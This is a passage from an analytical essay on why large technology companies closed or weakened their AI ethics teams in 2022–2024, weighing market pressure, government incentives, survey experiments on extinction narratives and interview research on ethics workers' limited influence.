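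The same pressure later spread to other firms. According to Nelson, current and former Facebook and Google employees told the Post that the success of OpenAI's tools had made the biggest companies afraid of falling behind. Companies that had moved carefully, with internal teams asking awkward questions, began to move faster. But Google more than doubled its ethics reviews in 2023, so it did not simply abandon scrutiny as it sped up.

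Advertising revenue, an older commercial motive than selling chatbots, may also have mattered. Josh Simons, a former AI ethics researcher at Facebook, said that closing such teams leaves algorithms "at the mercy of advertising imperatives", according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. This motive would apply to Meta and Twitter whether or not they were selling a chatbot.

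The problem of scale strengthens the case for embedding. In Shostack + Friends' *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams*, a security engineer who later worked at Microsoft recalls asking a colleague there about code reviews some 20 years ago and being told, roughly, that Microsoft did not require things that "don't scale". Questionnaires and automated checks do scale, so Microsoft could have preferred them to a central team without wanting less ethics work. But it laid off the last seven members of Ethics and Society instead of embedding them, so embedding cannot be the whole explanation.

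The change of owner best explains the timing at Twitter, but it does not explain the timing at Microsoft, Meta or Google, whose chief executives had all been in office for years.

The explanation that companies favored work on catastrophic risk is most plausible for Google and OpenAI, which had growing frontier-risk teams when they reorganized their older ones. But neither is known to have moved anyone from ethics or trust and safety work to catastrophic risk. The public evidence suggests that Meta did not favor catastrophic risk. In November 2023, the month Meta split up its Responsible AI team, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, made the same argument as the critics, warning that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems.

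### Speed before ethics, or catastrophe before present harms

A company's leaders could deliberately put present-harm work second in two ways. They might knowingly release products faster than their ethics staff think wise, or decide that people and money going to present harms should go to catastrophic risk instead. Both choices leave ethics staff with less influence, but evidence of a rush to market does not show that leaders prioritized catastrophic risk.

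The internal evidence suggests that firms chose speed over present-harm work. In the clearest example, a recorded meeting, Montgomery cites pressure to ship OpenAI's models as the reason for moving the team, and an employee warns about harm to society. Microsoft's leaders may have believed that other staff would deal with the harm, but they knew of the objection when they went ahead.

Platformer mentions another reason a company might not want such a team. Ethics staff write down risks, and a court can order the company to hand over what they wrote. A memo about copying living artists describes people who might sue, while a report on a model's possible use in a biological attack describes harm that nobody has yet suffered. This difference could make companies more comfortable with frontier-risk work, although no executive is on record giving it as a reason.

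No published recording, message or budget paper shows a leader putting work on catastrophic risk ahead of work on present harms. Such a preference is unlikely at Microsoft, because Montgomery was speaking frankly to the people affected and gave another reason. The lack of evidence is much less informative for Google and OpenAI, where no comparable recording of the decisions has come out, so the question remains open there.

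### Credit from governments

Companies might put present-harm work second without explicitly deciding to. If governments reward work on catastrophic risk more than work on bias, managers will tend to hire for the work that brings more credit. This would explain the cuts only if the rewards came before them and favored work on catastrophic risk.

The early closures cannot have been a response to the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, because Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and Twitch had already closed responsible-AI teams by then. The prospect of government approval probably did encourage companies to form the new frontier-risk teams, since OpenAI and Anthropic both cited the commitments when they announced theirs.

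Bender and Hanna call the commitments "toothless" and say they hinted at theoretical apocalyptic threats instead of emphasizing real ones. The commitments were voluntary, but they did cover present harms. The companies promised to test models for societal risks such as bias as well as biological and cyber dangers, and to prioritize research on discrimination and privacy. The commitments still favored frontier-risk work, because the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available. Checking an older photo-cropping or recommendation algorithm, as the ethics teams at Twitter and Twitch did, would not have counted toward them.

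The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 more clearly prioritized catastrophic risk. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. According to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, 11 attending organizations wrote an open letter saying the summit had overlooked discrimination, economic displacement and other existing harms. One signatory, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that the narrow focus would distract companies as well as policymakers.

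The organizers had said in advance that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to harms such as bias. That is a reasonable way to divide work among governments, but a company preparing for the summit would still have learned that ministers wanted to discuss frontier risk.

Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, went further than most of the summit's critics. She told Scientific American that even a broad focus on risks might be too helpful to corporations, and that regulation should start from people's rights. On this view, adding bias to the summit's agenda would not have been enough. She had become suspicious of the risk-based approach because the companies were ready to accept it.

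Meta's behavior around the summit supports part of the argument about credit. It assured the British government that it was still investing in its Responsible AI team, which suggests it thought work on present harms would earn some approval. But the government is not known to have penalized Meta for splitting up the team weeks later. Meta also did not rush to seek credit for work on catastrophic risk, since its first framework came more than a year after the summit.

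Government requests had a more visible effect after May 2024. The international commitments on frontier AI made that month gave Microsoft and Meta, whose ethics teams were already gone, a reason to write formal rules for catastrophic risk.

### Whether fear of extinction displaces other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

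The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

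Reading about existential threats from AI raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their belief that AI could cause those harms by 0.18 points. All four groups in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

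One exception came from the second experiment, in which people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small, non-significant change in the opposite direction. The drop was therefore probably due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

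Public concern is a poor guide to company budgets, mainly because participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, while a manager with ten posts to fill has to divide them between the two. The experiments also measured reactions to only five headlines, whereas an executive may spend years among colleagues who discuss extinction. And a few executives can set a budget that the public never sees.

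Other indicators of attention in 2023 are consistent with the experiments. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after that spring's news coverage of extinction risk from AI than before it. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. However, general interest in AI was growing so fast after ChatGPT that these searches might have risen even more without the talk of extinction.

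Outside groups that study present harms also continued to raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. DAIR received $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier $1 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Talk of extinction evidently did not stop these donors from funding such work, but a grant to DAIR does not replace a reviewer inside Google who can see a product before its launch.

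A company seeking public approval would also have little reason to neglect present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action, while people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If companies did favor frontier-risk work to improve their reputation, they were probably trying to impress governments, investors and AI researchers more than the general public.

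### How ethics staff lose influence without losing their jobs

In their interview study, Ali and colleagues describe ethics workers who had little influence even where their teams still existed. The study came out in June 2023, before OpenAI created Superalignment or Anthropic announced its frontier red team, so competition from those teams cannot have caused these problems.

Ali and colleagues call the central problem "decoupling", a gap between an organization's stated policy and what its staff do or achieve. A company can publish principles and hire ethicists while its managers still reward launches and growth. One former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatened someone's product launch. A director at another large firm said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each group had its own standards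 and launches already went through review.

Many product managers may not know that their company has a responsible-AI team. The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team at their company. This sample of acquaintances is too small to estimate a percentage, but a team that product managers have never heard of can influence very few launches.

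Performance targets made things worse because product teams worked towards measures such as revenue or monthly users, and their members' promotions depended on the results. An intern at a company that made money from user engagement had to look for proof that slowing the spread of harmful content would cost less than leaving it alone. He found none during his internship, partly because the company's data systems were not built to answer the question. Without that proof, the company kept promoting engagement.

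Engineers who agreed to test for fairness often asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. The ethicists frequently could not say, because neither the law nor research had settled on a threshold. Frontier-risk frameworks, such as OpenAI's from 2023, are built around thresholds. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the testers, but engineers knew what the rule was. Clear thresholds may have given frontier-risk teams more authority, even where executives had no preference for work on frontier risk.

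Ethics workers also took personal risks. One had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to have to stop a launch himself, without protection or enough seniority. Several interviewees cited Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. A company can lose ethics staff this way without announcing a cut, and those who remain may learn to object less.

The study provides limited evidence about particular firms. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom did not specialize in responsible AI. Many others declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. The companies are anonymous, so readers cannot match a complaint to Microsoft or Meta. However, a minority of interviewees described compulsory impact assessments that sent sensitive products to a committee for approval, and they usually liked the system.

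### What the end of frontier-risk teams implies

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team, which worked on catastrophic risk, far less computing power than the team expected and closed it after ten months. If executives had closed ethics teams because they cared more about catastrophe, they should have protected teams like this one. Jan Leike blamed "shiny products", and Microsoft's ethicists had made a very similar complaint about the rush to release OpenAI's models.

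This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI had no settled preference for work on catastrophic risk, because the company began refusing the team computing power while the team was still new. The disputed break-up of Preparedness in July 2026 is much weaker evidence, because leaders can change their minds in three years and OpenAI says the work continues under other managers.

A critic could answer that companies wanted the reputation of having such teams more than the research. OpenAI did gain publicity from Superalignment. But it closed the team in May 2024, an awkward time to give up a famous safety team because it signed the new international commitments on frontier AI that same month. It kept Preparedness, whose tests and risk thresholds were much closer to what it had committed to do.

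Governments may have protected some frontier-risk work better than executives' convictions did. A company that has promised to publish risk thresholds needs staff to test its models against them, whatever it calls the team. Most of the ethics teams that closed in 2022 and 2023 had no such promise to outsiders supporting their work, so they had to rely on persuasion when managers wanted to move faster.
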